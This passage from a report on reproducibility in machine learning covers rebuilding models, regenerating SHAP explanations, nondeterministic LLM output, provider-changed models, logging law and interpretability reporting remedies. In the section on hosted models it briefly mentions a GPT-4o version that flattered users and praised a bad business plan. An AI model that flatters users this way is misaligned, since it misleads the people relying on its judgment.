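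The team therefore had a commercial reason to stress how difficult the problem is. The difficulty is real, and researchers with no stake in ParallelM's products describe much the same one. Ghanta and colleagues document an engineering problem, and their paper is evidence that companies can lose the means to explain past decisions. It does not measure how often published interpretability results fail to replicate.

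### Rebuilding the same model

In *Building a Reproducible Machine Learning Pipeline*, Sugimura and Hartl (2018) described what they had to save at the lending company Tala to rebuild a model exactly. They count a model as reproduced only if it returns the same output as the original when both receive the same raw data. They attribute most, if not all, failures to reproduce a model to missing information.

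They found the history of the data hardest to preserve. Some databases contain running totals, such as the number of loans a customer has ever taken. If the total was 2 in March and is 3 now, an employee who looks it up today will give the March model the wrong input. Filtering by date doesn't help when the database keeps only the current total, so the employee has to recount from the original loan records. Saving a copy of all the data would avoid this, but is impractical for very large datasets.

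As a last safeguard, Sugimura and Hartl save a hash of the data, a short code calculated from the contents. If someone recalculates the hash and it matches, the data are almost certainly unchanged. If it differs, the data have changed, but the hash can't be used to restore the original. It also doesn't show where the change occurred unless the company saved separate hashes for parts of the dataset.

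Exact reproduction also requires keeping old mistakes. If a software package had a fault when the company trained the model, the rebuilt model needs the faulty version. Similarly, when Sugimura and Hartl find an error in a feature's code, they leave the old feature unchanged and create a new one. A lender that instead corrected its existing income calculation might later explain the refusal of 3 March with an income that the model never received.

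If a program uses random numbers first to shuffle the data and then to choose a sample, swapping these steps changes the result even with the same seed. The company must either reset the seed before each step or record the order of the steps. Rewriting a model in a second programming language for deployment can also introduce errors, which Sugimura and Hartl avoid by using the same code for research and production.

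At training time, their system saves the input data, features, correct answers, trained model and software environment. It writes each file's hash into a configuration file, along with the seed and the time. It then hashes the configuration file and adds the result to that file's name. If anyone later alters a saved file, the hashes will no longer match, and the company can detect this before it relies on the files.

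Sugimura and Hartl report that this made experiments dramatically faster, but they give no measurements, and their account covers one company. Their advice to save the trained model is particularly important for explanations because retraining on another machine can produce a different network even with the same seeds, as the earlier experiments with cats and dogs showed. If the original model is saved, a team can explain what it did without retraining it.

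### What one SHAP explanation requires

A lender that can repeat the prediction may still be unable to repeat its explanation. SHAP compares an input with background data, usually a sample of other inputs, and divides the difference from the average prediction among the features. For a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the contribution of feature *i* in the usual version of SHAP is

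φᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − average of feature *i* in the background data)

Suppose each missed payment adds 3 points to an applicant's risk score, and the applicant has missed two. If the people in the background data missed one payment on average, missed payments contribute 3 × (2 − 1) = +3 points. During a recession, the lender replaces the background data with a new sample in which the average is 2.5, and the contribution becomes 3 × (2 − 2.5) = −1.5 points. The model, the applicant and the score are unchanged, but in the explanation missed payments now lower the risk instead of raising it. Both results are correct, but they compare the applicant with different groups of people.

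To regenerate the March explanation, the lender needs everything in this table:

| What to store | What may happen without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | The explanation describes a newer model |
| The applicant's data, as they were on the day | A running total or a corrected entry changes the input |
| Background data | The contributions change, and some may change sign |
| Preprocessing code and its settings | A missing income becomes zero in one version and the average income in another |
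| Version of the SHAP library, and the options chosen | The new version may use another default, or the analyst may explain a probability where the original explained a raw score |
| Random seed | A method that samples combinations of features draws different ones |

The seed matters only when the calculation involves chance. The general-purpose version of SHAP estimates contributions from random combinations of features, while a version for decision trees can calculate them exactly. Even with the exact version, the software may have chosen the background data at random from a larger set, so the lender should save the selected rows.

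None of this needs much storage. A background sample of 100 people with 50 numerical features occupies about 40,000 bytes (100 × 50 × 8), and the lender can save it once for each model version. Linking every decision to the right model version takes more discipline. Privacy may also be an obstacle, because the background rows describe real people and the lender may have to delete some rows.

A cheaper option is to calculate the explanation on the day of the decision and save the result. The lender can then show what it would have told the applicant in March. But an auditor can't check a saved list of contributions without the model and the background data. With both, the auditor can rerun SHAP with a different comparison group, or change the number of missed payments and see whether the decision changes.

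### Explanation tools at an industrial partner

Regenerating an explanation is useful only if somebody can understand it. *Challenges Towards Production-Ready Explainable Machine Learning* (Veiber, Allix and colleagues, 2020), a short report from the University of Luxembourg, describes attempts to introduce explanation tools at an unnamed industrial partner. The partner had to justify automated decisions to auditors and wanted to find biases in its training data. For example, a model that isn't allowed to use a customer's gender might use another feature that closely tracks it.

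The partner's data were tables, and its models were random forests. Most of the available tools were for text or images, and some worked only with particular types of model, such as neural networks. When researchers had tested tools on tables, they had often used unusually tidy ones, but the partner's tables had missing values and overlapping categories. For one problem, a tool that plots the categories against pairs of features produced a cluttered picture in which no category stood out. The partner found the resulting explanations as hard to interpret as the original model.

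Simple surrogate models, such as the canary, were an alternative because they can imitate any type of model. Veiber and colleagues objected that a surrogate explains the main model's prediction only if it makes the same one. The two models may disagree mostly in unusual cases, which are often the ones people ask about. If a surrogate agrees with the main model on 95% of 10,000 decisions, the other 500 have no explanation, and they might account for a large share of the questions a complaints department receives.

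Security was another concern. Customers who know the reasons for decisions can adjust their behaviour step by step until the model gives the answer they want. Veiber and colleagues also cite research showing that, under strong assumptions, someone with access to explanations could recover part of the training data. A company that stores full explanations for auditors may therefore have good reason to show customers less.

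The report gives no success rates and doesn't describe a controlled test, so it can't show how common these problems are. It does show that good results on a research dataset can fail to carry over to a company's own data. Veiber and colleagues recommend systematically testing explanations with the people who will use them. They also warn that when a company has no explanations, its experts invent their own, which may contradict one another.

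### The same prompt, different answers

With large language models, storing the model, the prompt and the settings may not be enough to reproduce an answer. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports giving an open Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and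 8 with "New York City".

The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers many times for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

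Thinking Machines Lab disputes the popular explanation that the order changes mainly because a graphics processor does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor, the results were identical to the last bit. The usual calculations for generating text also don't need operations whose result depends on which part finishes first.

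The main cause, in its account, is the batch size, which is the number of requests a server handles together and depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The software divides sums among the processor's cores in whichever way is fastest for the current batch, so a request can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. To test this, the researchers rewrote the relevant calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were then the same. This is strong evidence for the cause, although the test used a single prompt and model. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this fix increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

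Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had given the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab disputes. Their measurements don't depend on it, however, because they changed the batch size and the hardware deliberately. They ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 configurations: two types of graphics processor, either two or four processors, and three batch sizes. They also compared three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but FP16 keeps more significant digits, and FP32 uses 32 bits. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition:

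| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so an early difference has more text to grow in. In one example, the leading candidates for the next token were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The percentages in the table are large partly because the competition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the first model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32, so higher precision removed most of the variation there.

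Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run at temperature 0. To save memory, they also offer software that stores a model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) warns that if the variation is left alone, an attacker might use it to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load. The problem persists, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes it in both live services and researchers' own tests.

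*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that variability in models is valuable and notes that deterministic calculations are generally slower on graphics processors. A company that has to explain past answers can partly avoid the dispute over determinism by saving each prompt and answer. It can then calculate a gradient-based attribution by feeding both back through the model, without generating new text. Rounding will still change the scores slightly, but it can't change the saved text.

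Some explanation methods require generating new answers. For example, an analyst might delete one sentence from a prompt and check whether the answer changes. In the Feynman experiment, no answer made up more than 7.8% of the runs, so two runs of the unchanged prompt would match at most 7.8% of the time. A different answer after the deletion would therefore be almost no evidence that the deletion caused the change. The analyst has to run both versions of the prompt many times and compare how often a particular statement appears in each.

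### Models that the provider can change

Many companies use models that run on a provider's computers. They can save the prompts and answers but not the model's weights, so they can't calculate gradients or inspect activations, even on the day of the decision they want to explain. They can only send altered prompts and compare the answers, and they lose that option when the provider withdraws the model.

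The provider may also change a model without changing its public name. When OpenAI corrected the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, the product was still called GPT-4o. Someone who later wanted to know why the flattering version had praised a bad business plan would have needed that version, because testing the corrected one would explain a different model's behaviour.

A customer can reduce the problem by choosing a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, and saving its identifier with each answer, along with the settings and any standing instructions sent with the user's prompt. These measures depend on the provider keeping the dated version unchanged. To detect silent updates, the customer can send the same test prompts every day. Server load can also change answers, so a single new answer doesn't prove an update, and the customer needs to compare many answers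 from before and after the suspected date.

Once the provider withdraws a model, the customer can no longer test it. If the customer trained a simple model on the hosted model's earlier answers, that simple model can still explain past cases, but only those where the two models agreed. Researchers can no longer reproduce a finding about the withdrawn model. They can only test whether it holds for another model, as the Second Look fellows did for Claude with 14 open models. If that replication fails, nobody can return to the original model to find out whether the first result was wrong or the models differ.

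### Logging duties

Veiber and colleagues' partner was concerned about the right to an explanation, which the researchers attribute to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 12 will require these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 will require the companies that supply and use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

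The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. These articles do not specifically require anyone to keep a SHAP explanation's background data, library version or random seed. A lender could therefore comply with the logging rules and still be unable to regenerate the explanation for a refusal. If the applicant asks for it after seven months, the lender may have deleted the log that identifies which model made the decision.

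## Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

Good records let a company repeat an explanation, but they can't make a chosen example typical or give a meaningless probe result a meaning. Researchers have proposed different remedies for different failures:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing code and data | Nobody else can obtain the result | The shared code repeats the original mistake |
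| Random samples, with the number of cases examined | Unrepresentative examples | Every case shows the same misleading pattern |
| Random-network baselines | Explanations that don't depend on training | The explanation depends on training but is wrong |
| Confidence intervals | Results that change with the sample or seed | A stable measurement doesn't support the claim |
| Hypothesis tests for circuits | Circuits that omit important parts or contain useless ones | A weak test misses a bad circuit |
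| Preregistration and reporting many specifications | Choosing the analysis that gives the preferred result | The planned analyses share a fault |
| Shared benchmarks | Methods tested under different conditions | A method works only on the benchmark |
| Continuous review | Criticism and failed replications that nobody can find | Too few people take part |

For most of these remedies, the evidence shows that they can expose a problem, not that papers using them replicate more often.

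### Sharing code and data

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of the 30 because these required new data or special hardware. They found both the original code and the data for seven of the remaining 22, and only the data for the other 15. They spent at most 40 working hours on each paper and did not contact its authors.

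| What they had | All completed experiments agreed with the paper | Some agreed | None agreed | No experiment completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If partial agreement counts as success, the success rate was 86% with code and data (6 of 7) and 33% with data alone (5 of 15). The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 42% to nearly 100% with code and data and 12% to 62% with data alone. If shared code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time.

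Shared code may not explain the whole gap. Researchers who publish their code may be more careful, or may use methods that are easier to repeat. The time limit also disadvantaged papers without code, because the team had to write new programs for them. Among the ten such papers for which the team completed at least one experiment, the new results agreed at least partly with the originals for half. Still, shared code saves time, which matters because a check that takes months may never be done.

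Other studies have produced very different rates. Gundersen and colleagues cite three in which researchers ran shared code and data and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the results. The attempt to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without the authors' code succeeded for 63.5% of them. These studies sampled different papers and defined success differently, so 86% and 33% are poor predictors of the rate in another field.

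Gundersen and colleagues also found that incomplete or badly documented code did not predict failure to replicate, but problems with data did. Replication failed in all five cases where the online dataset did not match the paper's description. The result for code is less surprising given that most faults in code are visible only when the code is shared, and six of the seven replications with shared code succeeded.

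The sample contains little interpretability research. It includes Zeiler and Fergus's work on visualizing image classifiers, but the team could not complete any of the 20 experiments from that work. Sharing code also can't correct a bad interpretation. Anyone who reruns guided backpropagation with the original code will get the same misleading outline.

### Samples, baselines and margins of error

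Lan and colleagues recommend countering cherry-picking by testing a random sample or all of the data and reporting the cases that don't fit. Researchers might then report that they found a recognisable pattern in 41 of 300 randomly chosen neurons. The arithmetic of selection is a strong argument for this approach, and the blind labelling of curve-detector images shows that it is practical.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes broader reporting rules. Authors should:

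- state which behaviour they are explaining and which kinds of explanation they considered
- report how much error remains in the best explanation they found
- report every explanation that fits equally well
- give a confidence interval, or show how the result varies with seeds, data and analysis choices
- compare the result with a suitable baseline, such as a random network
- state whether the claim describes what is in the activations, predicts behaviour or identifies a cause

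Most of these checks take little compute, even for large models. Researchers can calculate a confidence interval by resampling activations they have already saved. Several baselines need at most one extra run of the model. For example, a researcher can apply a random rotation to the activations in the layer under study, which preserves the distances and angles between activation vectors but mixes the individual neurons. If a claim about single neurons is equally well supported after the rotation, the original neurons were not special. A linear probe should perform about equally well before and after the rotation, so this baseline can't test claims based on linear probes.

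The randomisation test and the probing experiments are good evidence that baselines expose false or exaggerated claims. The evidence for the rules as a whole is weaker, because the paper does not compare replication rates between studies that follow them and studies that do not. A confidence interval covers only the variation the researcher sampled. Resampling sentences, for example, does not measure how the result would vary with a different SAE seed.

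### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Circuit papers usually report a faithfulness score and leave readers to decide whether it is high enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests of an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random input. The hypothesis is |P(circuit scores higher) − 1/2| < 0.1, so the circuit should win on 40–60% of inputs.
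- **Independence.** Once the researcher removes the circuit, the rest of the network should have no ability left at the task. Its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. The researchers add random paths to the circuit, which they assume are useless, and remove edges from them for comparison. Removing a real edge should change the score more than this in over 90% of comparisons.

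A circuit passes a test unless the data contradict the hypothesis at the 5% level. For minimality, Shi and colleagues correct for the number of edges tested. They applied the tests to six known circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled from a program) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calculating the proportion of "x" (compiled from a program) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
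| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a program's documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two compiled circuits are known to be correct, so the fact that they passed is evidence that the tests work. The other circuits can still be useful despite the failures, since in a looser test, removing any of the four did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. Shi and colleagues also used the results to improve two circuits, deleting about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

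The equivalence test measures how often a circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every input fails, while one that scores far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the rest passes. Readers therefore still need the faithfulness score.

A circuit can also pass because the sample is too small. For example, a circuit that outscores the model on 2 of 10 inputs passes, because a result this far from even would occur about one time in six if the circuit's true rate were 40%. The same proportion on a larger sample, 20 of 100 inputs, fails. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit, so a pass means little without the sample size.

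Redundancy also complicates the tests. In the OR network with two paths, a circuit with only one path leaves the other able to do the task, which violates the idea behind the independence test. A circuit with both paths violates minimality, because removing either path changes nothing. GPT-2 small has backup heads for the IOI task, which may partly explain why its circuit fails. The tests also kept each circuit's original experimental settings, so they don't show whether the results would hold under other reasonable settings.

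### Preregistration and many specifications

Preregistration lets readers distinguish the planned analysis from one the researcher chose after seeing the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends it but offers no evidence of its effect in interpretability. Mahale's study of the IOI circuit shows one benefit, since readers can see from the plan that 59% of the intended specifications produced no claim. A paper that described only the successful specifications might not have revealed this.

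Preregistration is easier to evade in interpretability research than in a clinical trial, where the data don't exist when the plan is registered. Anyone can experiment on GPT-2 small and then register the analysis that worked. A plan is more convincing if it commits the team to a model or dataset that none of them has examined. Even then, it doesn't guarantee a good analysis. Researchers must also be free to report unexpected findings, as long as they label them as unplanned.

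Reporting the results of many reasonable analyses also addresses selective reporting, without requiring a plan in advance. Suppose a team tries 24 reasonable combinations of metric, ablation method and prompts, and finds a behaviour in the late layers with 18 of them. The team would report 75% agreement and describe what the other six have in common. If all six ablate by replacing activations with an average, the conclusion depends on the ablation method.

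Miller and colleagues' tests and Mahale's study show that repeating an analysis under different combinations of reasonable choices can expose conclusions that depend on the analyst. The number of combinations, or specifications, grows quickly with the number of choices, but a team doesn't have to run them all. A random sample of 100 estimates the level of agreement to within about 10 percentage points. Deciding which specifications are reasonable is harder, because an analyst can raise the agreement by adding near-copies of the favoured one, and a critic can lower it by adding bad ones.

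### Shared benchmarks

A benchmark sets many of these choices for everyone who uses it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits and for locating concepts in a model's activations. Its tasks include indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and its language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

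For circuits, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. One of its two measures averages |1 − *f*| over circuits of many sizes. A score of zero is best, and a circuit at 140% does as badly as one at 60%. A method therefore gains nothing by exaggerating the model's preference or by choosing a convenient circuit size.

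Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit for IOI and measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. Some results from the two tests differ sharply:

| How the method scores edges | Distance from GPT-2 small on IOI (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best, 0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
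| Fast estimate, with activations from another input | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Fast estimate, with average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |

The circuits found by exact patching came closest to GPT-2 small's behaviour, but the method did worse than guessing at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing edges separately may not predict their combined effect. The two fast estimates recovered the known circuit about equally well, but the one using average activations matched GPT-2 small's behaviour much less closely. The benchmark evaluates circuits by inserting activations from another input, so it favours methods that do the same, as Mueller and colleagues expected.

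The benchmark also supports earlier doubts about SAEs. SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons at locating concepts, and a method trained to find the specific concept did best.

To reduce the risk of researchers tuning methods to familiar tasks, Mueller and colleagues included two question-answering tasks that researchers had seldom studied, and they keep some test data private. The private IOI sentences contain names and objects absent from the public ones, so a method cannot succeed by memorising examples. Researchers can still design methods that suit these particular tasks and measures.

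A competition based on the benchmark shows why it helps to test a method on several models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes ten methods from four teams. One method had a distance of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in a Qwen model, where random circuits scored 0.72. The method would have looked excellent in a paper that tested only IOI in GPT-2 small, the most familiar circuit, though the gap doesn't prove that its inventors tuned it to that model.

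Another team resampled the training data and discarded edges that appeared to help the model in some samples and hinder it in others. The method did well on most tasks, so measuring uncertainty may help researchers find better circuits. The evidence is limited because the team also changed two other parts of the selection procedure. The method also did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09 for a simpler method (lower is better), although that test had only 50 questions.

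### Auditing and continuous review

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post criticism, failed replications and partial results at any time, alongside normal peer review. Contributors would build a public record of their reviews, which might give them more reason to do this work. The community would debate guidelines there and revise them as evidence accumulates.

The platform would also record which claims depend on which others. For example, many researchers might use causal tracing to decide where to edit a fact in a model. Hase and colleagues found that tracing doesn't predict where editing works, so the platform could attach a warning to each of those decisions. Agents could help trace the claims and run the code, although automated checking has its own errors.

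The proposed platform has no results or users yet. Lan and colleagues cite reporting standards in genetics and medicine as precedents, which show that a field can agree on standards but not that this platform would attract reviewers. There is some evidence that formal requirements change behaviour. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study in which authors shared code more often after two machine-learning conferences introduced reproducibility checklists.

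Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor". For example, the matrix explanation of group multiplication would have satisfied many items on a reasonable checklist, but researchers found its faults only through a rival explanation. Looking for rival explanations is hard to turn into a checklist item.

### Objections to stricter rules

Some researchers worry that formal standards would discourage original work. Lan and colleagues accept that a new field benefits from freedom, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work. The research on curve detectors supports this exemption, because requiring blind labels and artificial images at the start might have prevented their discovery. The exemption should end when authors claim that a finding is typical or a mechanism is established.

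Others expect better methods to solve the problem without new statistical rules. The group multiplication case supports their view, because more data for either of the earlier explanations would not have revealed the unified one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, however, that many improvements, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are themselves statistical remedies, introduced one method at a time. Statistics can show that an explanation is inadequate, but researchers still have to come up with a better one.

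A third view is that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps people do something. This standard is sensible for a tool, since an engineer who uses ROME to edit a fact may not care why it works, but it is a poor test of a claim about the model's mechanism. Practical tests also need fair baselines, as the comparison of SAE probes with standard methods showed.

### One claim rewritten

The sentiment probes on BERT show how the reporting rules would change an ordinary result. A typical paper might claim:

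> BERT represents sentiment in every layer, because linear probes predict it much better than guessing.

Under the rules, the same experiment would support a narrower claim:

In a test on 1,000 film-review sentences, linear probes predicted sentiment from every layer of BERT much better than guessing. However, they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Their advantage over the random copies tended to grow in later layers, but this trend would need to be confirmed in a new test. The experiment covered one model and one dataset, and did not test whether BERT uses the information that the probes detected.

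A full report would also give each layer's accuracy with a confidence interval, and the results for other reasonable ways of combining a sentence's activations. The main extra work is running the 100 random copies and fitting probes to them, since the copies need no training.
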